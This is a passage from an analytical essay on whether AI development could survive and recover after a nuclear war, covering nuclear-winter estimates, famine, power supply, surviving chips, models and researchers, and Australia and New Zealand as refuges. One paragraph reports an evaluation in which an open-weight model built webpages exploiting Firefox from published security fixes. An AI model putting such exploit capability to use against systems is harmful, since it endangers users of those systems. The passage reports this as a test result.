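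Lawrence Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, has done the most useful work for judging between them. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues simulated the same war with different amounts of fuel. With 10 kg of fuel burned per square meter, the soot soon left the atmosphere and had no effect on the world's average climate. With 160 kg per square meter and a hundred simultaneous firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. Robock and colleagues list this among the studies with "very similar results" to their own, but the results are similar only in the high-fuel case, and even there the cooling was much shorter.

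Fires in a dense city center might cause lasting cooling when fires in a spread-out suburb would not. According to Jehn, estimates of how well modern cities would burn vary so much that nuclear winter could be anything from impossible to guaranteed. Jehn adds that other scientists cannot easily obtain the Los Alamos data and code to check the work, while critics of the Rutgers group call its assumptions too pessimistic. Both sides may also be biased, since the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons paid for both laboratory studies and the Rutgers researchers want to abolish those weapons.

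The Los Alamos result is no reason to worry less about a war between the United States and Russia, because the team modeled only a hundred small weapons. In the 2,000-warhead scenario, four times as many explode in or near cities, and each is 7 to 33 times as powerful.

### What the National Academies would and would not say

The National Academies committee did not take a side in this dispute. It considered climate modeling relatively sound but judged that scientists understand much less about fires, ecosystems, society and how a war would be fought. It noted that different reasonable assumptions about smoke can lead to "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario." It also criticized some earlier studies for assuming that a country would use its whole arsenal. This criticism counts against the most extreme soot estimates.

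The committee gave no probability of a nuclear winter and did not estimate the soot, cooling or famine from any of its scenarios. Its main recommendation was that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. In February 2026 Jehn wrote that no such comparison existed.

The next major assessment will come from a United Nations panel of 21 scientists, which the General Assembly voted to set up in December 2024. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* gives 2027 as the date for the panel's report. The panel will cover the effects on climate, agriculture, health and the world economy in the days, weeks and decades after a war. Until someone measures how much fuel modern cities contain and tests the fire models properly, it seems sensible to plan for both a mild and a severe winter.

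### Whether new foods could prevent the famine

Some researchers think people could prevent most of the deaths, even in a severe winter. Much of this research comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies "resilient foods", those that people could still produce in large amounts with little sunlight. Farmers could move cold-tolerant crops toward the equator and build simple greenhouses. Coastal countries could farm seaweed. Factories could turn wood and crop waste into sugar, or feed natural gas to bacteria and harvest the protein.

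Jehn, who works with ALLFED, sees nothing in physics or current technology that would keep humanity from growing enough food in a nuclear winter. Jehn cites a 2024 study which concluded that continued trade, rapid adaptation and food aid could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. That study is largely compatible with Xia's, because Xia's team estimated what would happen if countries stopped trading and changed little, while the 2024 team estimated what countries could achieve by cooperating almost perfectly.

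Many of these foods take a lot of energy to produce. In *The Impact of Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios on Renewable Energy Production*, Varne, Blouin and colleagues (2024) calculated what share of the world's primary energy it would take to feed everyone on one food alone.

| Food | Share of the world's primary energy |
|---|---|
| Mushrooms | about 10% |
| Fat made from petroleum wax | 17% |
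| Seaweed, mostly for drying | 21% |
| Protein from bacteria fed on natural gas | 31% |
| Vegetables under artificial light | about 1,300% |

The table shows that indoor farming under lamps could be only a minor source of food, and that several other foods would compete directly with industry for gas and electricity. Simple greenhouses and relocated crops need much less energy, and nobody would rely on a single food.

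The Rutgers group objects that there would be too little time, because people would use up their food reserves within months and new crops need seeds, fertilizer, workers and knowledge that many countries would not have. ALLFED's researchers concede that nobody has finished growing crops in the light and temperatures of a nuclear winter, although trials have begun with Pennsylvania State University, and that low-income countries could still suffer malnutrition without aid. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, their study of diets built from such foods, lists the survival of industry, energy supplies and trade among its major uncertainties.

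Jehn considers trade and coordination the weakest points, and knows of no clear plan for maintaining either after a nuclear war. This seems the most serious problem, because the countries with the most capable chemical plants and paper mills are also likely targets, and a government that expects famine would find it very hard to export food. Resilient foods could probably save a great many people in countries that still had electricity, factories and ports, but it would be unwise to count on them to feed the whole world.

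### Sunlight, wind and water for electricity

A nuclear winter would also reduce renewable power. Varne and colleagues used the 150 Tg climate simulation to estimate the output of existing solar and wind farms. In the first full year, solar output would fall by 74% worldwide and wind by 41%, and both would take over a decade to recover completely. Solar farms in the northern middle and high latitudes would keep at most a fifth of their output, while those in the tropics would keep about 45%.

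Wind suffers because the sun drives it, by heating some parts of the Earth more than others. A turbine's power depends on the cube of the wind speed, so a small change matters a great deal. A uniform 16% drop in speed would be enough to cause the loss:

0.84³ ≈ 0.59.

These losses would hurt less today than in a world that ran entirely on renewable energy. Wind and solar supply only about 5% of the world's primary energy, and Varne and colleagues put the total loss, including biofuels made from food crops, at around 4%. But the loss would be decisive for a data center that relied on its own solar farm. New panels would do little to replace the lost power, because a solar farm would take 3 to 12 years to generate as much energy as was used to build it, compared with 1 to 4 years normally.

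Hydroelectric dams matter more to AI work because the first new training runs after a war might well happen near them. Varne and colleagues did not model dams but expected them to suffer less than wind or solar. The National Academies cite a fall in rain and snow of up to 8% after a small war. The effect on a dam depends on evaporation. Suppose 100 units of rain normally fall on a river basin, 60 evaporate and 40 reach the dam. If rain drops to 92 units and evaporation doesn't change, the dam gets 32, a loss of 20%. If evaporation also drops by 8%, as it might in cooler weather, the loss is only 8%. In either case, a dam could still power a large data center.

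In a severe winter, rain and snow would decline much more, and some of what fell in the far north would stay frozen on the ground. The Nordic countries have plentiful hydropower and cool air, which attract data centers in peacetime. But Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) warns that these countries face especially acute risks to their farming and fisheries.

Cold weather would make data centers easier to cool, but it could also freeze the public water pipes that many of them use. Jehn describes a 2026 study which found that deeper frost would probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

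### How hunger would compete with AI work

AI uses a small part of the world's energy, but in a famine even small amounts would matter. Figures from Varne and colleagues imply that growing mushrooms for one person's whole diet takes about 210 watts of electricity. The 80 kilowatts needed to run forty AI chips could therefore grow food for about 380 people, and the power used by a 100-megawatt training site could grow food for 470,000. A hungry country might well choose to run the forty chips, especially if the model helped engineers repair machinery or helped farmers grow unfamiliar crops, but running the training site would be much harder to defend.

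Labor and money would be under similar pressure. Rich countries need few farmers because they have fuel, fertilizer and machines. If these ran short, many people would have to work on the land, and greenhouses, fertilizer plants and food factories would need the electricians and chemical engineers who could otherwise repair data centers or chip factories. The National Academies also expect displacement to leave farmland short of workers.

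A government that cannot feed its people may not last. None of the famine models includes revolt, mass migration or state collapse, so a country could lose its ability to run a data center even if the models project enough food for most of its people. Some skilled people would move to places with more food, which could help AI work there.

### A mild winter and a severe one

If the Los Alamos team is right about the soot, or if few cities burn, food would be expensive for several years, but most countries with money could buy it. Poor importing countries would suffer the worst hunger. People would run existing AI models wherever they had chips and power. Countries outside the war could train new models within a few years, and their return to the frontier would depend more on chips and electricity than on the weather.

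With 16 to 60 Tg of soot in the atmosphere, hunger could delay chipmaking even in places that were not hit. The National Academies expect the worst effects on farming north of 30 degrees latitude. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential chipmaking machines, materials and memory, are all in that region. Japan grows less than 40% of the calories it eats, so a Japanese chemical company could have an undamaged factory but no workers to spare for it. Cooling on this scale might add five years or more to rebuilding the chip industry, and until then anyone training new models would have to use surviving chips.

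With 150 Tg of soot, data centers in the United States and China might survive intact with almost nobody left to operate them. People in a few southern countries could still run open-weight models, and might train modest new ones if they had enough chips. Returning to the frontier would probably take several decades, much longer than temperatures would take to recover, because most of the people who know how to make advanced chips live in the countries that would starve.

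## The chips, models and researchers that would survive

Hunger and blackouts would idle many AI chips without destroying them. People's ability to use those chips later would depend on how many still worked, which models had surviving copies, and how many researchers and engineers were alive. Models would almost certainly survive because they are so easy to copy. Chips and experts would be less likely to survive, and both would take years to replace.

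### How many chips would be left

A reasonable working figure for countries other than the United States and China is 7 million H100-equivalents. They have about 8 million if they hold 18% of a world total of around 44 million, but that share may be slightly too high. 何 cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75% of frontier AI capacity at the end of 2025. If China has 10%, the remaining countries have 15%, or 6.6 million H100-equivalents.

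One way to judge a loss is to work out how long ago the world had only as many chips as survived. If the stock grows by the same factor every year,

years undone = ln(1 ÷ share left) ÷ ln(yearly growth).

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. Over the past year it grew 2.6-fold.

| Share of chips lost | H100-equivalents left, from 44 million | Years undone at 3.3-fold growth | Years undone at 2.6-fold growth |
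|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (all in the United States) | 12 million | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 82% (all in the United States and China) | 8 million | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 440,000 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

These setbacks are surprisingly small, but the estimates depend on factories continuing to make chips. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the industry sold around 30 million H100-equivalents that year, about four times the number outside the United States and China. Google's chips alone accounted for 2 million in one quarter, according to Epoch AI.

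Losing that production would matter more than losing existing chips. Destroying 82% of the chips would shrink the world's stock by a factor of 5.6. Even if no existing chips were destroyed, five years without new ones would leave the stock 119 times smaller than if it had kept growing 2.6-fold a year. Growth that fast may not last, and Epoch AI doubts that spending on AI infrastructure can keep multiplying unless AI transforms the economy. But even if the stock would have grown only 1.5-fold a year, it would be 7.6 times smaller after five years without production.

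New chips can take months to install, so some would survive outside data centers. If the delay between sale and use is one quarter, more than seven million H100-equivalents are now in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished buildings, about as many as the total stock outside the United States and China. A war could easily destroy those in Taiwan or at American construction sites, but governments looking for chips should check ports and server factories as well as data centers.

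### What the surviving chips could train

GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. With 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed, repeating it would take

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 500,000 seconds,

or about six days. The chips would draw 70 megawatts and the whole site about 140. This is well within reach of existing buildings. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 megawatts each. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents was the largest in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and would not stand out now.

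| Working H100s in one place | Power for the site | Time to repeat GPT-4's run | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 19 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 2 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 6 days | 5 months |

Survivors could also train a useful model for much less than GPT-4 cost. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links, and V3 matched the GPT-4o of the time on many tests. A site that size needs about 3 megawatts of power. Any country with a few thousand good chips in one place and the people to run them could therefore train new models.

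Training a new frontier model would be harder. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 took about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would take four years on a hundred thousand H100s and five months on a million. Seven million could in theory finish it in three weeks, but they would be scattered over dozens of countries, and nobody could connect them into a single machine.

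### What would get in the way

The distance between sites matters because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results. In the usual method, each chip works on different data, and after every step the chips share their corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, the corrections come to 200 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would need at least 160 seconds to send them, while the calculation might take ten seconds, so the chips would be idle almost all the time.

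Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, partly solves this problem by having each site train alone for several hundred steps before it shares anything. If sites exchanged results every 500 steps, they would calculate for 5,000 seconds and then send data for 160, a loss of about 3%. DeepMind demonstrated the method with small models and eight groups of chips. Later teams have trained larger models over ordinary internet connections, but none has come close to a frontier run. The method could still help a group of countries combine a few medium-sized sites if the cables between them survived.

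Breakdowns would be a constant problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that unexpected faults stopped Meta's training run 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about once every three hours. Hardware caused more than three quarters of the stops. The run was still productive over 90% of the time because Meta's software found most faults and restarted the job automatically.

With 100,000 chips, the same fault rate would stop the run every half hour. If each stop lost about 18 minutes, as Meta's did, the six-day run would take about two weeks. That delay would be tolerable, but the site would have to replace about 150 to 350 faulty chips, and a team without Meta's software and experience would lose far more time at each stop.

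Some chip owners would be unable to help run their machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes most of the world's AI compute to a handful of American companies, led by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These companies often build data centers abroad, and a government that took one over might find the machines locked, because cloud companies encrypt their customers' data and may control access from another country. Local engineers could erase the machines and start again. This should work for Nvidia chips, because their software is installed on computers around the world. It would be much harder for the chips that Amazon and Google designed for their own data centers, and Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

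In countries that have never trained a large model, the first problem may be that a data center's local staff know how to replace a server or repair a pump but have never started a training run. Pilz and colleagues note that the location of an AI supercomputer does not determine who uses it, since customers rent many of them remotely.

### How fast the chips would wear out

Meta's figures also give a rough failure rate. Of the 419 stops, 148 came from faulty processors and 72 from faulty high-bandwidth memory. Over a year that would be

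(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

of the chips. If 9% broke for good every year, 62% would still work after five years, 39% after ten and 15% after twenty.

The true loss is probably smaller, because Meta counted every fault that stopped the run, including some that engineers can clear by restarting or reinstalling a chip. If only a third of the faults were permanent, about 74% of the chips would remain after ten years. But assuming a constant failure rate could also understate the loss, because Meta's chips were fairly new, and electronics tend to fail more often in old age as repeated heating and cooling cracks the solder.

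Newer figures on chip lifetimes mostly measure how long companies keep training models on a chip, rather than how long it takes to break. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading AI chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. For all notable models, the median is closer to two years. Companies stop training on these chips because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity. If no new chips were available after a war, owners would have no reason to retire old ones. According to Epoch AI, many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, though their physical lifetime is still disputed.

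The supercomputer Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, provides better evidence of how chips age. It ran for almost seven years with 18,688 Nvidia processors and needed three rounds of large-scale repairs, one of them to the circuit boards. Engineers later found that the failures depended strongly on cooling. A government could therefore make its chips last longer by running them cooler and below full power, which it might have to do anyway to save electricity.

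Storing some of the chips would help even more. A country with 30,000 could run 10,000 and keep the rest as spares. If it lost 9% of its running chips a year, it would use up 900 spares annually, and the reserve would last 22 years if chips in dry storage do not decay. Fans, pumps, power supplies and network cables would wear out too, but technicians could take these from idle servers, and many countries could make simple versions of them.

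On these figures, about 2.7 million of the seven million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China would still work after ten years, even if no new chips were made. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the independent laboratory with the most compute, had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. For at least a decade, wear alone would not stop survivors from training new models, but it would make a late return to the frontier harder, since the largest possible training run would shrink a little every year.

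### Models, papers and code

At one byte per weight, a large model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on one hard disk. A nuclear war is very unlikely to destroy every copy of the popular open-weight models. The greater risk is that survivors in some places may have no copy within reach when the internet fails. A university or government could prevent this by keeping a few disks in a dry room.

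One of the best of these models, the Chinese GLM 5.3, broke into Firefox in a test by Epoch AI. It started from published security fixes, worked out what flaws they repaired, and built webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer. Bogaart and colleagues report that it failed to do the same with Chrome, though a stronger model or better instructions might have succeeded. A model that can analyze unfamiliar code this well would be useful to survivors who had to repair control systems after the manufacturer was gone, and equally useful to anyone who wanted to attack those systems.

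A model must fit in the memory of the chips that run it:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion weights, and several other leading open-weight models are about as large. At one byte per weight, it needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs 13 chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. If engineers round each weight to half a byte, the answers get slightly worse, but the model fits on one server that draws about 11 kilowatts, including cooling.

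Survivors could run such a model without AI chips. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token, or 16 gigabytes at half a byte each. An ordinary server whose memory delivers 400 gigabytes a second could therefore generate at most 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The server would be slow with long documents and could serve only a few users. But banks, hospitals and universities in nearly every country have big ordinary servers, so running existing models would not depend on any particular data center.

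Closed models are more vulnerable than open ones because the few companies that hold their weights guard them against theft, which limits the number of copies. Some copies are still kept outside the companies' own offices, because large cloud providers run models from OpenAI and Anthropic for customers. After a war, someone might have an intact copy but be unable to decrypt it.

Losing every closed model would be a fairly small setback, because Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that these laboratories are six to nine months behind their American rivals. The setback would be larger if American companies had much stronger unreleased models.

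Published research would survive on a huge number of computers. Public training data is quite portable. FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages with 15 trillion tokens, takes up 44 terabytes, so it fits on a few hard disks. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, stored a copy of its active public projects on film in an Arctic mine in 2020. The copy predates most of the software that people now use to train language models, but it includes PyTorch, which much of that software depends on.

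The most valuable missing knowledge would be the methods that leading companies never published, such as how they select data and train models to reason. Survivors could make up for some of this by further training an open-weight model, which takes far less computation than training one from scratch. A few hundred chips would be enough to adapt a model to local languages or crops.

### How many researchers and engineers would die

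In 2022, 42% of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were working in the United States and 28% in China, according to the American think tank MacroPolo. The other 30% were elsewhere. Many of those in the United States came from other countries, which Freedom Frequency attributes to higher salaries, better access to compute and the chance to work with other talented researchers. A war would remove most of these attractions, and some of the survivors would presumably go home.

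Nobody appears to have estimated how many AI researchers a nuclear war would kill, but a simple calculation gives a range:

share surviving = 1 − share in the attacked countries × share of those who die.

If half of the AI researchers in the United States and China died, 65% of the world's AI researchers would survive. If 90% died, 37% would survive. In the largest war that Xia's team modeled, the explosions kill 360 million people in seven countries, about 17% of their combined population. AI researchers would die at a higher rate than average in such a war, since they live mostly in big cities. It seems plausible that a heavy attack on cities would kill half of them, while a counterforce attack might kill far fewer.

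The people with the most experience of frontier models are much more concentrated. A leading laboratory has a few thousand employees, many of them in one metropolitan area. A 500-kiloton warhead can start fires over almost 200 square km, so the fires from one or two could reach most of a laboratory's staff at work or at home. Its foreign offices would survive, but might have no one who had run a full-scale training job.

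Famine could kill more researchers than the explosions. In a severe nuclear winter, most of the 30% of researchers outside the United States and China would also be at risk, because many of them work in Europe, Japan and South Korea. The number of trained people alive five years after the war might depend less on targeting than on which countries had food and would accept immigrants.

Chip engineers are even more concentrated. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, mostly in Taiwan and many within commuting distance of three clusters of fabs. A war over Taiwan would endanger a large share of the world's experience with advanced chips. Chip designers are more spread out. IAPS notes that Nvidia and AMD each employ tens of thousands of people and have large offices on several continents.

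### Skills that nobody has written down

IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* distinguishes explicit knowledge from know-how. A company can get explicit knowledge by licensing it, reading research, taking a product apart or stealing documents, but know-how comes only with experienced people. An engineer may have learned that a certain machine drifts when the weather changes, or which of two hundred steps to suspect when chips fail in a certain pattern. If that engineer dies, a colleague has to relearn this by trial and error, ruining wafers in the process.

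Training AI models also takes unwritten skill, but less of it. Engineers have to recognize when a run is going wrong, decide whether to restart from an earlier copy, and find a faulty cable among thousands. Some have recorded how they did this. Meta published the daily log of the team that trained its OPT-175B model on 992 A100 chips in 2021 and 2022. In about two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team removed more than 100 servers from the run for checks or repair. A new team could learn a lot from that log.

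Training a model also takes far fewer people than making advanced chips. DeepSeek listed around 200 contributors to V3. A group of that size could not run an advanced fab, which together with its suppliers employs tens of thousands. A country with one good university department and some experienced data center engineers could probably assemble a group able to train a modest model within a year or two. A few dozen refugees from a leading laboratory would speed this up considerably.

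### AI as a substitute for lost researchers

AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. The best evidence that they can do the harder parts is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every test, ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts.

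Survivors would be short of chips as well as researchers, so they would want AI that could help them choose experiments more efficiently. Suppose a team spends half its time thinking and writing code, and half waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking and coding instantaneous, the team would work only twice as fast. If AI also chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, the waiting would shrink from 50% of the original time to 22%, and the team would work 4.6 times as fast.

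But Opus 5.5 is a closed model, and survivors might not have it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If open-weight models are six to nine months behind on this skill too, they are two or three doublings behind, and the best one would have scored about 0.3 to 0.6 when Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. That is well below the best human attempt, but such a model would still be useful to a country with few researchers. If the trend continued, the best open-weight model would score higher by the time of a later war.

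The lack of large data centers would limit the number of AI agents doing research more than their quality. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes an estimate of how many AI agents the world could soon run at once, with an upper bound of nearly 2 billion if all of them used models that need little computing power. At that rate, 1% of the world's chips could run up to 20 million. Even if a model good enough for research needed a hundred times as much computing power, those chips could run up to 200,000 agents, probably more than the number of people who do advanced AI research today.

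Most of those agents would be unable to test their ideas, because a chip that is running an agent can't also run experiments. A country with 10,000 chips might sensibly use 1,000 for agents and the rest for experiments and training. Those 9,000 chips would then limit the pace of its research, however many agents it could run. Agents could do more on problems that need little computation, such as writing software to make old chips faster or to restart a failed run automatically.

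AI would be least able to replace the people who work with their hands. A model can explain how to align a laser or which connector to check, and a technician with that help would surely learn faster than one with only a manual. But a model cannot clean a mirror, and its training data lacks most of what experienced fab engineers know, because they never wrote some of it down and their employers kept the rest secret. A new fab could therefore spend years making bad wafers even with thousands of AI advisers.

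## Australia and New Zealand

Researchers who study global catastrophes name Australia and New Zealand more often than almost any other countries as places where industrial society could survive a nuclear war. Both are far from the most likely battlefields and grow much more food than they eat. But neither makes advanced chips, and both import most of their liquid fuel. Australia could train and run AI models for some years with the chips it has, while New Zealand would mainly contribute electricity and food.

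### Ranking islands as refuges

The ranking of islands as refuges began with a study of disease. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) scored 20 island states on how well they might survive a deadly outbreak. Matt Boyd runs a small research company in New Zealand, and Nick Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago. In 2022 they published a similar study of nuclear winter.

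Researchers first assessed which of 38 island nations could still feed themselves after a nuclear war. They reduced each country's normal food production by the percentages Xia's team had calculated for different amounts of soot. A country passed if it still produced 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, about enough to keep people from losing weight. With 150 Tg of soot, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu passed.

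Any surplus could feed other people:

extra people = population × (production per person − 2,200) ÷ 2,200.

For Australia, with 25.7 million people and 9,483 kilocalories each, this gives 85 million.

Boyd and Wilson then ranked the islands on each of 13 factors that might help a complex society keep working, including energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, education and political stability. They averaged the ranks to compare the islands. Peer review later changed some of their numbers but not their conclusions.

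| | Australia | New Zealand | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food with 150 Tg of soot (kilocalories per person per day) | 9,483 | 4,000 | 3,486 |
| Extra people it could feed | 85 million | 4.2 million | 0.2 million |
| Energy produced as a share of energy used | 320% | 76% | 88% |
| Manufacturing index (China = 1) | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.0006 |
| Average rank among eight islands | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

An average rank is a crude measure because it gives internet use the same weight as food. It also reflects peacetime conditions. New Zealand scores well on communication because 91% of its people use the internet, but Boyd and Wilson found on closer study that the country had only four undersea fiber connections and relied on two foreign cloud companies.

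*No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a newer review, reached a similar conclusion about Australia. It drew on 152 documents about nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and other disasters, and found Australia resilient to the widest range of these threats, though still dependent on trade. Its support is only partly independent, because Boyd is a co-author and the review compared countries by counting how often the literature favored them.

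### What would run out without trade

The philosopher Toby Ord has written that New Zealand should come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions. Boyd and Wilson disagree, and think a country with plenty of food could still decline as it used up refined fuel and parts it can't make, and end up farming much as people did in the 18th century.

A study commissioned by New Zealand's government in the 1980s predicted that a nuclear war would cause failures in shipping, transport and communications, and mass unemployment, even if no weapon hit the country. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Nuclear winters know no borders, so research has wider implications*, the government has never updated the study. A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute argues that digital technology has since made the country less able to recover.

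Fuel is the clearest problem. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and buys most of its liquid fuel from Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues put its diesel reserves at 284 million liters, or 28 days of normal use, in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*. Strict rationing would make the reserves last for months.

New Zealand could grow enough wheat to feed its whole population, and cart it to the mills, with as little as 5.4 million liters of diesel a year in a normal climate, or about 14 million if a severe nuclear winter reduced yields by 61%. Farmers could use biodiesel from canola instead, but New Zealand would have to build the refineries first. A 100-megawatt data center running on diesel would burn a normal year's supply for the wheat in about eight days, so a sensible government would not allow it.

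Electricity is a better prospect because New Zealand generates most of its power from rivers and underground heat, which need no imported fuel. PHCC, a public health research center, points to two weaknesses. A single cable connects the grids of the two main islands, and part of the hydropower system is set up to supply one aluminum smelter. The smelter uses roughly an eighth of the country's electricity and depends on imported ore, so a collapse of trade would probably close it and free several hundred megawatts in the far south. Some of that power could be used for AI, though it is more than any data center in the country could use.

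Australia has ample coal and gas, which would be valuable if soot reduced the sunlight reaching its solar farms. Its weakness is also liquid fuel. Mines, farms and repair crews all need diesel, and in 2019 Australia imported more than eleven times as much refined oil as it exported.

A shortage of a single product can threaten a rich country. In 2021, China restricted exports of urea, an ingredient in a fluid that many modern diesel trucks cannot run without. Australia got 80% to 90% of its urea from China and had only a few weeks' supply of the fluid. Janet Egan, a former policy director of the government's Office of Supply Chain Resilience, discussed the episode in an interview for *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (Walker, 2026). Her office had built models to find such weak points but missed this one because the trade data did not separate high-grade urea from the kind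 used as fertilizer.

The government solved the shortage within months by persuading a fertilizer factory to delay its closure and make high-grade urea from the lower grade. This is good evidence that Australia can improvise in a crisis, but the factory needed a chemical from Germany, and Australia also bought some urea from Indonesia. After a large nuclear war, dozens of such shortages might appear at once, with no German suppliers to help.

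### Data centers and chips

Australia has about 250 data centers with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 53.7 gigawatts in the United States, according to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Most of this capacity serves ordinary business computing. There seems to be no public count of the AI chips in either Australia or New Zealand. If 5% to 10% of the Australian capacity serves AI chips, which is only a guess, the country has

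70 to 140 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 50,000 to 100,000 H100s.

New Zealand certainly has far fewer AI chips. Amazon and Microsoft have both opened cloud regions around Auckland, but a planner there should probably count on only hundreds or a few thousand good ones.

Australia has planned far more data center capacity than it has built. ServerNews' *NVIDIA расширит присутствие в Австралии* (2026) reports that projects by Nvidia's local partners could reach 2 gigawatts by 2027. But *Australia Data Centre Pipeline* (Sean, 2026) found that in six months companies added 5.2 gigawatts to their plans and switched on only 0.1. RenewEconomy argues that the supply of chips, rather than power, will limit AI data centers worldwide through 2027. If a war began in the next year or two, Australia might therefore have several large sites with power connections but no chips.

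The biggest proposed data centre is the Western Downs Digital Park in rural Queensland. Anthropic signed a lease for the first stage in September 2026 and hoped to start using it in 2027. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) gives the planned computing capacity as 1.44 gigawatts in four buildings. *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives 2.16 gigawatts, perhaps because that figure includes cooling.

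The federal environment regulator cleared the Anthropic data center on 25 November. Days later, Queensland suspended its own decision for 60 business days to study the effects on power, water and local infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026). *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust* (Whiteman, 2026) describes local suspicion of the project.

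If the first building opened with as much computing power per megawatt as Amazon's campus for Anthropic, its 360 megawatts would support about 230,000 H100-equivalents. That would be several times what Australia probably has now, so the country's computing power after a war would depend heavily on whether the war came before or after the building was filled with chips.

### Engineers, mines and the missing fabs

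Australia's universities have good machine learning groups, and New Zealand's are smaller but capable. Some of the best Australian researchers work abroad, and Egan says many would love to return if AI companies trained models in Australia. Even now, Australia seems well able to assemble a team of a few hundred people who could train a modest model. People who have managed training runs on tens of thousands of chips would be much harder to find.

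Australia mines iron, copper, lithium, bauxite and rare earths, and could make many of the cables, pipes and simpler electrical parts that data centers must replace as they wear out. It also has a manufacturer of large transformers, which would help with grid repairs if the manufacturer could get the special steel for transformer cores.

Australia and New Zealand both have research clean rooms, and Australia has some small specialist production, but neither country has a fab that can make AI processors or the memory they need. Egan doubts that Australia should try to enter the business, because it lacks the workforce and has no particular advantage. Ore is a tiny part of what a chip requires, so a country with abundant quartz could still be decades from making an H100.

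### Egan's case for training compute

Egan, now at the think tank CNAS, wants Australia to have several gigawatts of AI training clusters by 2030, paid for by the leading AI companies. Her main argument is that hosting them would give Australia bargaining power. Companies can run models almost anywhere, but they prefer to train them in one or two places, and moving a huge training site is expensive. In return for hosting, Egan would ask for guaranteed access to frontier models, a share of the computing time for public research, and information about unreleased models for Australia's AI Safety Institute.

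Anton Leicht, another researcher, has put more emphasis on computing power for running models, since a country mainly needs to use them. If war cut Australia off, scattered inference sites would be harder to destroy than a large training cluster, but the cluster would give the country a much better chance of making new models.

Walker objected that real leverage might take 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute, which looks out of reach for a country with about 1.5 gigawatts of data centers. Egan replied that hosting half of one leading company's training compute would be enough. This dispute matters less for recovery after a war, because with the American companies and their government in ruins, Australia would have nobody to bargain with over access. The number of working chips already in Australia would matter more.

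Copyright law is also an obstacle to Egan's proposal, because AI companies will not pay to license copyrighted material for training in Australia. In July 2026 the government was still signaling that creators should control the use of their work, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). An emergency government could quickly suspend copyright, but it would still lack the cluster that the companies had declined to build.

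The US government runs its own copy of an OpenAI model on its El Capitan supercomputer, and Egan also suggests that Australia could arrange something similar for secret work. After a war, such a copy would be more useful than its cost suggests, because it would keep working even if every server in the United States stopped. Without one, Australians would depend on open-weight models, and Egan warns that China may stop releasing its best models in that form.

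### Would the war reach them?

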